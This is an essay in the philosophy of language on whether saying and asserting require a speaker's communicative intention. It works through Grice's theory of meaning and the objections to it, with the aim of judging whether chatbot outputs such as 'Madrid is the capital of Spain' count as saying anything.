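# Does saying something require a speaker's intention, and can language models say or assert anything?

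## What are we asking when we ask whether something was said?

A geography teacher tells her class, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." A museum sign has the same words printed on it. On a beach, wind blows dry sand into grooves that happen to have the shape of that sentence. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "What is the capital of Spain?" and gets back "Madrid is the capital of Spain."

Philosophers of language were arguing about whether somebody says something in cases like these long before there were chatbots. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) held that saying something requires meaning it, and that meaning something is having a certain kind of intention towards an audience. If he was right, the teacher says something, the wind does not, and the chatbot's case depends on whether it has intentions of that kind. His opponents hold that the rules of a language, applied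 to the context, can determine what is said without anyone's intentions playing a part.

"Was anything said?" is a poor way to put the issue because it can stand for at least four questions. Is the string of words a meaningful sentence of English? Does this occurrence of it express a proposition, a content that can be true or false? Does anyone say that Madrid is the capital of Spain? And does anyone assert it, or put it forward as true? A yes to one of these does not settle the next, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

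In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) ask whether Claude's output in the Madrid example is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and whether it expresses a true proposition. They answer yes to both. They think it is harder to say whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they do not try to answer that question. A reader could therefore accept everything they argue for and still hold that nobody in the exchange said anything.

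### One sentence, up to four tokens

A parent leaves a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" It contains two words if one counts "homework" once, and four if one counts every inscription. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens* (2026), uses the note to explain a distinction that the American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced in 1906. A type is the repeatable word; a token is one particular occurrence of it, in one place at one time. The note has two word types and four word tokens. Sentences come in types and tokens as well. (Engineers also use "token" for the chunks of text, often fragments of words, that a language model processes as units. Those are model tokens, and the two uses need keeping apart.)

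As a type, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a meaningful English sentence no matter who or what produces it, whether the teacher, the sign, the sand or the chatbot. People who point out that a chatbot's output is good English are right, but that is a fact about the sentence type and doesn't settle whether the chatbot said anything.

The first disagreement is over whether the grooves in the sand are a token of the sentence at all. Stone and Stojnić think they are not. On their view, neither a gust that sounds like "Spain" nor wave marks that spell it are words of any language. They argue that the right sound or shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a token of a word. People who misspell or mispronounce a word still produce it, so the right form isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because the same sound can be a token of "capital" or of "Capitol", and something other than the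 sound has to determine which. Stone and Stojnić think the process that selected and produced the word determines this, while Grice's followers would look to the speaker's intention.

Even when an output is undoubtedly a token of a sentence, it can be unclear what proposition it expresses. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples is "That goes back there." Anyone who knows English knows its conventional meaning, the meaning it has in the language whoever uses it. But nobody can judge it true or false without knowing what "that" and "there" stand for on the occasion. The Madrid sentence needs little filling in apart from the time to which the present tense applies, but chatbots regularly output sentences that need more. Stone and Stojnić quote ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, inviting a writer to send over "those pieces", apparently her essays. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's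 intention fixes what such a phrase refers to. If he was right and ChatGPT has no such intention, the output would be English but would not express a complete proposition.

### What words mean and what people mean by them

Speaker meaning, as distinct from conventional meaning, is what a person means by producing an utterance on a particular occasion. The two often coincide, as when the teacher tells her class about Madrid. Grice's best-known idea concerns one way they can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet." The sentence means only that the man has no conviction so far, but someone who utters it will often suggest that the man has committed a crime and will be convicted.

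An implicature is something a speaker conveys in this way without saying it. In Grice's example, one person remarks that he is low on petrol, and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't logically imply that the station is open, but it would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the other person believes it is open. The other person can cancel the suggestion without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open."

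The Madrid sentence can carry implicatures too. If a traveller asks whether he should look for his embassy in Barcelona and someone replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain," he'll understand that he should look in Madrid. The speaker meant that, but she said only that Madrid is the capital. His inference depends on the speaker having a reason for choosing this remark over others. There is no such reason behind the grooves in the sand. The chatbot's case is much less clear, because its output does fit the user's question, and part of the dispute is whether a fitting output amounts to a remark that somebody chose.

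For Grice, speaker meaning is entirely a matter of what the speaker intends, and specifically of an intention that the audience is meant to recognise. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns that the word "intention" causes trouble here. A communicative intention in Grice's sense is different from an everyday plan, such as the plan to finish a paper tonight. Philosophers also use "intentionality" for the property of being about some object or state of affairs. Maps and written inscriptions have this property, though they have no plans. So showing that a chatbot lacks communicative intentions doesn't by itself show that its output is about nothing. Leighton asks whether a model that outputs "The capital of France is Paris" "has said something", but thinks it more useful to ask in what senses, and for which purposes, a model takes part in linguistic practice. That is reasonable, but saying something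 is one of the ways a model might take part, so it still needs an account.

### Saying and asserting

A token can express a proposition without anyone saying that it is true. Suppose the traveller reasons, "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassy is there." The words after "if" express the proposition that Madrid is the capital, but he might be unsure whether it is. The German logician Gottlob Frege drew attention to such clauses to distinguish a content from the act of putting it forward. Peirce made the same distinction when he remarked that one can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition.

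The most widely used vocabulary for these acts comes from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin noticed that a speaker who says something does several things at once. She makes noises. In making them, she utters words of some language, in a grammatical order and as belonging to that language, which Austin called the phatic act. She also uses those words with a more or less definite sense and reference, which he called the rhetic act. Together, these make up the locutionary act, which is saying something "in the full normal sense".

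Austin offers tests for telling these layers apart. A monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered the word. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it has uttered the words but has not used them with their meaning. English grammar marks this second difference. *He said "The cat is on the mat"* reports only the words he uttered, whereas *He said that the cat was on the mat* reports what he used them to say.

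Austin did not elaborate on how much the locutionary act requires of a speaker's mind. *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) fills this gap by requiring "something akin to" intentions at two levels. The speaker must intend to produce a sentence of the language and must intend to use it with its meaning. A teacher who tests a microphone by speaking the Madrid sentence into it has produced an English sentence that she understands. On this reading, she still has not said that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because she wasn't using the words for their meaning. If this is right, saying something requires intentions, even apart from any intention to persuade or inform an audience. But this is an interpretation of Austin, and a conventionalist would want an argument for it.

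Austin distinguished the locutionary act from the illocutionary act, which is what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning, promising, asking or asserting. He counted separately what she brings about *by* saying it, such as convincing or alarming somebody. He thought that, in general, anyone who performs a locutionary act also performs some illocutionary act. The two are different descriptions of one utterance. In his example, "It is going to charge," a hearer may know exactly what the speaker said about the bull but be unable to tell whether it was a warning or a plain statement.

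John Searle, though otherwise sympathetic to Austin, objected in 1968 that the distinction between locutionary and illocutionary acts does not hold. He held that anyone who says that Madrid is the capital presents it as true, and that presenting something as true is itself a very general illocutionary act, of which asserting and predicting are more specific kinds. *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* replies that "force" here covers two different things, presenting a content as true and the social act of telling someone something. A person who merely supposes that Madrid is the capital also represents the world as being that way, but performs no act towards an audience. The paper's other example is an actor, who can say on stage that something is so without being at fault if it is false. This example gives weaker support, since Austin himself classed such speech with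 uses of language that are not "the full normal use".

Guesses are enough to separate saying from asserting, so we need not settle the dispute between Searle and Austin here. A quiz contestant with no idea of the answer who guesses "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has said that Madrid is the capital but has not asserted it. Searle could agree, since on his view guessing and asserting would be two kinds of illocutionary act. The dispute does matter for chatbots, because if Searle was right, a chatbot cannot say anything without performing an illocutionary act. Austin's view at least leaves open that it can.

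Theories of assertion disagree about what an assertion requires, but the museum sign shows that the words alone are not enough. While the sign hangs on the wall, visitors will naturally take the museum to vouch for it. Once the museum has thrown it out, its sentence still expresses a true proposition, but it is hard to name anyone who is asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* makes the point with an obsolete label on a bottle, which in a weak sense still presents something as true although no one applies it to the contents any longer.

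### "The sign says", "the clock says"

English speakers use "says" freely despite these distinctions. They might remark that a sign says Madrid is the capital, that a clock says ten past four, or that a chatbot says something. This usage doesn't by itself settle whether chatbots say things.

But people also talk this way about clocks. A clock that stopped this morning still "says" ten past four, and people mean only that its hands point there. If the everyday verb proved that chatbots perform locutionary acts, it would prove that clocks do too, and nobody believes that. Stone and Stojnić note that people likewise report what a test or a search "found", and they use Searle's phrase for it, "metaphorical attribution". Searle's explanation was that tools are extensions of human purposes, so people find it natural to describe them in terms that fit their users and makers. Given Austin's grammatical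 point, *The chatbot said "Madrid is the capital of Spain"* may also be only a report of which words appeared on the screen.

Equally, one loose use does not show that every use is loose, so the sceptic can't rest a case on it either. Some ordinary reports contain a different sort of evidence. Stone and Stojnić discuss the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had found him almost a dozen holiday camps for his children, "all of them real", and that the children were now enrolled in one. The verb "found" is weak evidence here. But Klein matched the names in the output to actual camps and checked the output against the facts, which makes sense only if he took the words to refer and to be true or false. His report bears on whether the tokens express propositions, but leaves open whether anything said them.

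### How a chatbot comes to output the sentence

In outline, engineers build a current chatbot by first training a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its numerical parameters until it assigns high probability to the text that actually comes next. They then train it further on ratings of its answers, which come from people or from an automatic scorer, such as a "reward model" that has learned to predict which answers human raters prefer. When a user types a question, the system usually places it after a "system prompt", which contains standing written directions from the company that deploys the model, and may add retrieved documents. The model computes probabilities for the next model token, and the system samples one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", is complete.

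Older automatic text differs from a chatbot's in a way that affects who, if anyone, says the sentence. A program also composes the announcements on a railway station's display, but engineers decided which data the words would report and which words would report them. Stone and Stojnić observe that chatbots generally have no such data to put into words, and that no designer chose the particular expressions they produce. If the display announces a delay, we can trace the sentence back to people who arranged for it to mean that. Nobody at Anthropic arranged for Claude to answer this user with this sentence about Madrid, so anyone who wants to identify who said it will need another way to do so.

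## What did Grice think it takes to mean something and to say it?

Grice tried to state exactly what a person has to intend in order to mean something, whether she uses words, a gesture or a car's headlights. He published his first account of meaning in 1957 and kept revising it. His account of saying builds on his account of meaning, so any problem with the account of meaning also affects the account of saying.

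### Spots and bus bells

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, noticed that the verb "mean" behaves differently when we say that a child's spots mean measles and when we say that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, then the child has measles, and a doctor would contradict himself if he said that they meant measles but the child didn't have it. The rings can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. We can also conclude that the conductor meant by the rings, or at least should have meant, that the bus was full, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

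Grice called the first sort of meaning natural and the second non-natural. In natural meaning, roughly, one fact is evidence for another. Grice preferred this distinction to the common one between natural and conventional signs, partly because some gestures have non-natural meaning without being conventional in any ordinary sense. So he did not start by assuming that non-natural meaning needs a convention.

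The grooves on the beach have natural meaning, since they mean that the sand was dry and that the wind blew across it. A chatbot's output has natural meaning too. For example, a garbled answer may mean, to an engineer, that something is wrong with the sampling settings. The dispute is about whether the grooves or the output have non-natural meaning.

Grice rejected the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson's attempt to explain non-natural meaning by regular association. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker. Grice replied that people often wear a tail coat because they expect to go dancing, and onlookers often infer this, but putting on a tail coat doesn't mean, in the way a remark does, that the wearer is going to a dance. Stevenson had added that the tendencies must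 depend on conditioning that goes with the sign's use in communication, but Grice thought this made the account circular. He also objected that a theory of this type explains only what a sign means in general, and not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he suspected was the more fundamental notion.

### Building the definition

The conductor, unlike the spots, intends to make somebody believe something. Grice thought that to mean something, a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what she is trying to get them to believe. He added this second requirement because of cases like the following. Suppose I leave another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think that man is the murderer. I intend the detective to form a belief, but I haven't meant anything by the handkerchief. I don't intend him to recognise what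 I'm trying to get him to believe, because my plan works only if he doesn't find out that I planted the handkerchief.

That is still too broad. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he intends her to recognise that intention. But Grice thought it wrong to say that Herod *meant*, by presenting the head, that John was dead. He thought the same about a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, and about a father who leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to find. All three openly let somebody know something, which Grice wanted to distinguish from telling.

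Grice found the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, he'll become suspicious whatever he thinks I intend, just as he would if I had left it in his room by accident. If I show him a drawing of the same scene, its effect depends on whether he thinks I'm informing him of something or just doodling. Grice held that I mean something by the drawing but not by the photograph, because only the drawing's effect depends on Mr X recognizing my intention.

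So a speaker means something by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, she intends three things:

- *Effect*: the audience is to respond in a certain way, for instance by believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
- *Recognition*: the audience is to recognise that she intends this response.
- *Reason*: the audience is to respond at least partly because they recognise it.

"Utterance" here means anything a person does to get a meaning across. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the definition with a driver who flashes her lights at an oncoming car at night. The other driver wonders why, concludes that she wants him to believe his lights are off, and reasons that she probably wouldn't want this unless they were off. She intended him to reason this way. She meant that his lights were off, because that is the content of the belief she intended him to form.

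For Grice, recognising the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not just cause the response. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a sign that Grice wants him to blush. The recognition produces the blush but isn't the man's reason for blushing, since people do not blush for reasons. Grice therefore denied that the grunt means anything. The intended response has to be something the audience has some control over, such as believing or doing something. Similarly, a policeman means something by waving a car down, but not by standing in its way to stop it.

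Grice said that he had no wish to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". A speaker rarely formulates her intention beforehand. We normally take her to intend what people normally convey by her words, and if that leaves doubt, we consider what would fit her other purposes. For example, we assume that a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. We judge the intentions behind actions other than speech in much the same way, and Grice took this to show that linguistic intentions are not a peculiar kind of intention.

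### Intentions the audience doesn't see

In 1964 P. F. Strawson argued that a person can have all three intentions and still not be communicating. In his example, a man arranges fake evidence for something while another person watches. The man knows he is being watched, but the watcher doesn't know that the man knows. The man expects the watcher to realise that the evidence is fake, and to reason that the man wants him to believe what it suggests and wouldn't want that unless it were true. The watcher is to form the belief because he recognises the man's intention, as Grice required, but the man is still secretly manipulating him.

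The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* retells a more everyday case from Dennis Stampe. An employee is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. He also wants the boss to know this, but an open signal would be crude. When he picks up a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile of pleasure. He intends the boss to notice that the smile is fake and to infer that he has a good hand and wants the boss to know it. He also intends the boss to think that he hoped the smile would pass as real. His smile also satisfies the definition, although he has deliberately avoided telling the boss anything.

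Strawson added the requirement that the speaker also intend the audience to recognise her intention that they recognise her intention. The American philosopher Stephen Schiffer showed in 1972 that this only postpones the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his series of examples. Alice is at the piano when Bob comes in, and she wants him to leave, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice. She intends him to leave because he recognises that she wants him to, but she also intends him to think that she is relying on the noise to drive him out. Strawson's requirement excludes this case, because Alice is hiding from Bob how she means his recognition to work. On another evening, she arranges for a friend to tip Bob off. Bob now sees what she is relying on, as she intends, but she has led him to think that he wasn't supposed to see it. Another requirement can exclude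 this case too, but then someone can construct a new case with a further layer of concealment.

Schiffer concluded that everything involved in meaning something must be open to both speaker and audience. He proposed that the speaker's intention must be mutual knowledge, which other writers call common knowledge: speaker and audience both know of it, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Grice thought this endless series was a problem, but it is a smaller one than it looks, because mutual knowledge doesn't require infinitely many thoughts. Two people who face each other across a table with a candle on it both know the candle is there, and since each can see the other looking, each could work out as many further levels as anyone asked about. They need only have learned about the candle in a way that also shows each of them that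 the other has learned about it.

In *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), Grice considered whether the regress would stop by itself, because at some point the intentions would become too complicated for any human being to have. He wasn't satisfied with that, since nobody could say where that point lay. He preferred to keep the three clauses and add a ban on concealment. Informally, the speaker must not rely on any step in the audience's reasoning while wanting the audience to think that she doesn't rely on it. The employee at the bridge table breaks this rule, because he relies on the boss noticing that the smile is fake but wants the boss to think that he is relying on it going unnoticed.

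Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why a definition of meaning should exclude this kind of elaborate deception but allow plain lying. A defender of Grice has a fairly good answer. A liar hides that she disbelieves what she tells you, but she is open about wanting you to believe it, and the ban applies only to hiding what she wants you to believe. Schiffer's further objection, that some of his more intricate cases may get around the ban, is harder to dismiss.

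### The captured American

John Searle objected to Grice's account in 1965 with the example of an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. The soldier wants the troops to believe that he is a German officer, so that they will let him go, but he speaks no Italian and hardly any German. He recites the one line he remembers from school, Goethe's "Kennst du das Land, wo die Zitronen blühen?" ("Do you know the land where the lemon trees bloom?"). Searle thought that the soldier could have every intention Grice required and still not mean, by those words, that he is a German officer. Searle concluded that what a speaker means by her words depends on convention as well as intention.

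Grice replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the case is no longer a counterexample once it is described carefully enough. Perhaps the soldier expects the Italians to think only that a man who barks German at them is probably a German officer. Then their recognition of his intention is not a reason for their belief, and he does not satisfy the reason clause. Or perhaps he intends them to think that the sentence means "I am a German officer". Grice compared that version to a case in which a little girl who is learning French wrongly believes that a certain French sentence means "Help yourself to a piece of cake." Grice knows she is wrong, but he says the sentence to her beside a cake, and she helps herself. He thought it clear that he meant she was to have some cake, whatever the sentence means in French.

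The parallel is convincing about meaning, but it would be very odd to report that Grice *said* she could have some cake. Searle's example may be persuasive partly because of the same oddity.

### Which effect?

Grice's opponents also argued that the definition was too narrow. In 1957 he required the speaker of an ordinary statement to intend the audience to believe it, and they gave examples of people who mean what they say without that intention. A friend who reminds a man that a woman's name is Rose isn't trying to give him a new belief, because he believed it all along and had only forgotten it. A pupil who tells her examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 isn't trying to change the examiner's mind about the date.

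For reminders, Grice suggested that the speaker intends the audience to have the belief actively in mind. For statements in general, Grice (1968), in *Utterer's Meaning, Sentence-Meaning, and Word-Meaning*, made a larger change by proposing that the speaker intends the audience to think that *she* believes what she states. She will often hope that they come to believe it too, but that is a further aim. This accounts for the pupil, who wants the examiner to think that she believes the right date. It also means that a chatbot would have to intend the user to believe something about the chatbot's own beliefs, instead of something about Madrid, as the 1957 account required.

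Some cases are hard to fit to Grice's definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a station employee who reads out the departures and doesn't care whether any passenger believes her. She surely communicates that the London train leaves at four. Schiffer treated such examples as meaning in an extended sense that depends on the standard cases. William Alston doubted that this works, and it does look like a way of protecting the definition from counterexamples. People who speak without an audience raise a related problem.

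The reason clause has difficulties too. A speaker who presents an argument wants her listeners to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not because they trust her, yet she still means the conclusion. Schiffer dropped the clause because of cases like this. Grice kept it because without it he could not distinguish Herod from someone who tells Salome that John is dead.

### What Sperber and Wilson keep and drop

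Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson founded relevance theory, an account of how people interpret one another's utterances. In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (2015), they think Grice was trying to draw a line where there isn't one. They keep the effect and recognition clauses of his definition and drop the reason clause.

Sperber and Wilson's argument starts from an example of Grice's. Someone invites a man to play squash, and he answers by showing his bandaged leg. Grice allowed that the man could mean that he can't play, but not that his leg is bandaged, because anyone can see that. Sperber and Wilson ask us to imagine a woman in a long skirt who wants to convey that her leg is bandaged. If she lifts the hem just far enough to show what might be the edge of a bandage, her audience has to trust her a little. With each further inch they need to trust her less, until they can see the bandage for themselves.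 By then she is only showing that her leg is bandaged, not meaning it, but no particular inch marks the change. Grice could say that she means it as long as recognition of her intention plays any part, but then most cases of showing somebody something would count as meaning.

They replace Grice's three intentions with two. The communicator has an informative intention to make certain propositions "manifest" to the audience, which means making the audience more likely to entertain them and accept them as true. She also has a communicative intention to make it mutually manifest to herself and the audience that she has the informative intention. Mutual manifestness is similar to Schiffer's mutual knowledge but makes weaker psychological demands. The account also covers vague communication. When Mary opens a window at the seaside and sniffs appreciatively so that Peter will notice, she wants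 to share an impression, and there may be no single proposition that she means.

On this theory Herod does communicate with Salome, so the theory counts more of what people do as communication than Grice's does. It still excludes anything that lacks intentions, because a communicator must intend to inform and intend to be open about doing so.

### From meaning to saying

The driver who flashed her lights meant that the other car's lights were off, but she didn't say so. For Grice, saying something also requires using words that conventionally mean it. Someone says that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if she means this by an utterance whose conventional meaning supplies that content. This is why philosophers report that, for Grice, saying something entails meaning it.

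Convention narrows down what a speaker can have said, but it doesn't always settle it without context. Grice (1975) discusses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice." Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion knows that the speaker said, of some male person or animal, either that he couldn't rid himself of a bad habit or that part of him was caught in a tool. To know exactly what the speaker said, one would also need to know who "he" was, when she was speaking, and which sense of the phrase she had in mind.

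Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, stresses that Grice distinguished what a sentence means, what a speaker says by uttering it, and what she means by uttering it. A speaker can mean something but not say it because her words don't express it, as in the cake example and in implicatures such as the one about the petrol station. A speaker can also utter a sentence without meaning what it expresses, like the teacher testing her microphone. On Grice's account, the teacher says nothing, and neither does a speaker who is being ironic. Many philosophers find the result about irony hard to accept.

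Grice deliberately used "say" in a narrow sense, and he added further conditions to it. In "She is poor but honest", the conventional meaning of "but" suggests some contrast between poverty and honesty. Grice didn't want to count that suggestion as part of what the speaker says. So a speaker can mean something, and her words can conventionally convey it, without her having said it. This refinement makes no difference to the cases of the teacher, the wind and the chatbot, because the Madrid sentence contains no word like "but".

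### Where do sentences get their meanings?

Grice thought he could explain conventional meaning by intentions too, so saying would still rest on intentions even if it depends on conventional meaning. In a late essay that Neale quotes, he wrote that "what words mean is a matter of what people mean by them." His first suggestion, in 1957, was that a sentence means that snow is white if, roughly, that is what people intend to get across with it.

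Grice's account can seem to get the order wrong, because Anne conveys that she knows where the keys are by uttering "I know where the keys are", which already means that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Grice's behalf that Anne's intention makes it the case that she means something, and the sentence is an efficient way to let her audience recognise that intention. A person can manage without a sentence. Asked how she feels, Anne might just pull a bottle of aspirin out of her bag. Convention also limits what a sensible speaker can intend. Anne can't reasonably utter the sentence about the keys to convey that ostriches don't fly, because she has no reason to expect anyone to recognise that intention.

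Mark Platts raised a more serious problem. English has infinitely many sentences, and nobody has ever used most of them. The unused sentences have meanings, even though there are no intentions with which people usually utter them. Appealing to what speakers *would* intend if they used such a sentence doesn't help much, since they would intend it because of what the sentence means.

Grice's 1968 proposal suggests a solution. He supposed that speakers have "procedures" in their repertoire, things they are ready to do in suitable circumstances. Some are basic procedures for individual words, and others are for combining words in a certain grammatical order. Together these yield a procedure for each whole sentence, including sentences nobody has used. An English speaker who has never come across the Madrid sentence is still ready to utter it with the intention that her audience think she believes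 Madrid is the capital of Spain. The sentence means that Madrid is the capital in any group whose members have that procedure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Grice's account does not fully reduce meaning to intentions, and that by 1968 he was no longer offering such a reduction. The procedures for words already assign them interpretations, and the definition of speaker meaning already mentions propositions. Grice also said that speakers implicitly accept the rules of their language, but admitted that he couldn't explain what this acceptance is beyond behaving as the rules require. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility of reversing the order of explanation, by defining ordinary speaker meaning partly in terms of sentence meaning and treating cases like flashed headlights as an extension.

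This gives the conventionalist some support, but less than one might think. Even if sentence meaning is basic, it doesn't follow that a sentence's meaning is enough for someone to say something with it. Grice's condition that the speaker must mean what she says would have to be judged on other grounds. And even if the meanings of English sentences come from the intentions of English speakers, it doesn't follow that each occurrence of a sentence needs its own intention to have its conventional meaning.

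Convention alone seems to be enough for some acts. A poker player who says "check" at her turn has checked, even if she intended to bet. Followers of Grice usually reply that such acts belong to the study of institutions like card games, and that telling somebody something is different. Still, the example shows that words can have an official effect without the matching intention. A central question in the dispute is whether saying is more like telling or more like checking.

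### The Madrid sentence, clause by clause

The table applies Grice's conditions to the teacher, the wind and the chatbot, using the 1957 version of the intended effect.

| Condition | Teacher | Wind | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends the audience to believe that Madrid is the capital | Met | Plainly unmet | In dispute |
| Intends them to recognise that intention | Met | Plainly unmet | In dispute |
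| Intends the recognition to be part of their reason | Met, if she expects them to take her word for it | Plainly unmet | In dispute |
| Has no hidden intention about how they are to reason | Met | Nothing to hide | Depends on whether it has such intentions at all |
| Produces words whose conventional meaning supplies the content | Met | In dispute | Met on most views |

Whether the teacher meets Grice's reason clause depends on how she teaches. If she points to a map that marks Madrid as the capital, and relies on the map to convince the class, she is closer to showing them than to telling them, and it is doubtful that she meets the clause. Sperber and Wilson would say she is both showing and telling.

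The only open question about the wind is whether the grooves are words, and Stone and Stojnić deny that they are. Either way, on Grice's account the wind doesn't mean or say anything, because it has no intentions and so fails every condition that requires one. This holds even if a walker reads the sentence and comes to believe it, because the conditions concern what the producer intends the audience to do, and the audience's response can't supply that intention.

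Likewise, the chatbot's user learning the capital of Spain from the output, or even taking the chatbot to be telling her, doesn't satisfy any of the clauses. They require the chatbot to have an intention, and some require more than others. A system that aims to give the user a true belief might meet the effect clause. To meet the recognition clause, it would also need an aim concerning what the user thinks about its aims.

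Grice didn't require people to consciously plan to inform anyone, so we can't rule the chatbot out merely because it doesn't. We also can't rule it in merely because its answer fits the question, since Grice used fit and relevance to decide *which* intention a speaker has, as with the man who wants a pump at a fire. We already know that the man has purposes, but whether the chatbot has any is in dispute.

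Grice's definition also doesn't require the intention to belong to whatever physically produces the signal. He noticed that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, although it would be unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the light's changing on a particular occasion. He thought there was still "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". For the traffic light, these are the intentions of the public authority that arranged for red to mean stop, but it is much less clear whose intentions would be relevant to a chatbot's output.

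## Can a person say something without meaning it?

A woman hears her boss slam his office door and remarks, "The boss is in a great mood today." She means that he is in a bad mood. Grice held that saying something requires meaning it, so on his account she hasn't said that the boss is in a great mood. She has only made "as if to say" it, in Grice's phrase.

If Grice is wrong about people like her, we can't conclude that nobody said anything just because there was no communicative intention. Human speech is a good test case because we know that speakers have intentions and can usually find out what they were.

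### Irony

In *A Gricean rearrangement of epithets*, Zvolenszky uses the remark about the boss to explain how Grice's theory treats irony. An implicature usually depends on something the speaker has said, but by Grice's rule the ironist has said nothing from which her audience could infer that the boss is grumpy. So Grice widened the definition of implicature to include what people convey by making as if to say something. Her remark then implicates that the boss is grumpy, which is what she means.

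In *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, Kent Bach treats it as a truism that speakers often say what they don't mean. He adds that people can say something and mean nothing at all, as they do when they recite or translate. He uses "say" only for Austin's locutionary act, the one we report with *She said that the boss is in a great mood*. In this sense, a speaker who remarks ironically that the boss is in a great mood still says so, even though she doesn't mean it.

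This is partly a dispute about a word. Grice admitted that his sense of "said" might be somewhat artificial, and the chapter grants that his rule is right if "say" means "state". But the choice of sense also affects Grice's project of explaining every kind of linguistic meaning in terms of speakers' intentions. If what a speaker says is always part of what she means, her intentions always help explain what she says. But if an ironist says something she doesn't mean, her utterance has a content that her communicative intentions don't account for, and that content needs another explanation. The chapter suggests that Grice insisted on the stronger sense of "say" mainly because it supported his project.

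Ordinary usage supports Bach's view. Suppose a colleague takes the remark at face value, asks the boss for a rise and comes back complaining, "You said he was in a great mood!" The woman will probably answer that she was being sarcastic, and she is unlikely to deny having said it.

That doesn't show that saying something requires no intentions at all. According to *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a speaker also has a semantic intention, which determines what she takes her words to mean as she is using them. Her communicative intention concerns how she wants her audience to take her utterance. The ironist still has a semantic intention, since the joke works only if she uses "great mood" in its ordinary sense. She lacks only a communicative intention that matches her words.

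### Slips of the tongue

In a slip of the tongue, the speaker doesn't intend to use the word that comes out. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but utters "Rats belong to the family Felidae." His sentence is meaningful but false, because "rats" still means rats. In a trivia contest he would lose the point, even if everyone realised it was a slip. Stone and Stojnić conclude that what he meant differed from what his words meant by the conventions of English.

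The lost point is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules of a quiz may go by the words a contestant utters, just as the rules of poker go by the word "check". People who notice such a slip usually say something like "Sorry, I said rats, I meant cats," which suggests that they think they said something. But "I said rats" may mean only that the word "rats" came out, so it doesn't settle whether the man said *that* rats belong to the cat family.

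Zvolenszky tries to accommodate slips within Grice's framework. Her main example is Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775), who calls someone "the very pineapple of politeness" when she wants to say "pinnacle". Mrs Malaprop does not intend to convey anything about fruit, but according to Zvolenszky she commits herself to a claim about a pineapple. Zvolenszky calls this an unmeant commitment and proposes adding such commitments to Grice's theory. A Gricean can then agree that hearers may hold a speaker to what her words express, but deny that she said it in Grice's sense.

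This protects Grice's definition of saying, but it concedes most of the conventionalist's view. The claim about the pineapple is a content of Mrs Malaprop's utterance whether or not we call it something she said, and the conventions of English determine that content independently of her communicative intention.

An intentionalist could still appeal to a distinction that Saul Kripke drew in 1977 when discussing names and descriptions. He distinguished what a speaker intends to refer to on a particular occasion from her general intention to use an expression for a certain thing. The quiz contestant has a general intention to use "rats" for rats, and perhaps this gives his slip its meaning. That is a good reply for the contestant, but it doesn't help with Mrs Malaprop, whose general intention is to use "pineapple" for a highest point. In her case the intentionalist would need a still more general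 intention, such as to use English words as other people use them.

### Pointing at the wrong thing

In 1978, David Kaplan described the best-known case of a speaker pointing at the wrong thing. Without turning round, a man points to the place on the wall behind him where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." But someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan thought the man had said of Agnew's picture that it showed one of the century's greatest philosophers.

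By 1989 Kaplan had come to think that the speaker's intention fixes what such a "that" refers to, and that pointing is "a mere externalization of this inner intention". This seems to imply that the man refers to Carnap's picture. But he intends to refer to the picture of Carnap and also to the picture he is pointing at, because he believes they are the same picture. An intentionalist can argue that the second intention counts, since it is the only one the man has given his audience a way to recognise. This preserves Kaplan's original verdict while still letting intention fix the reference.

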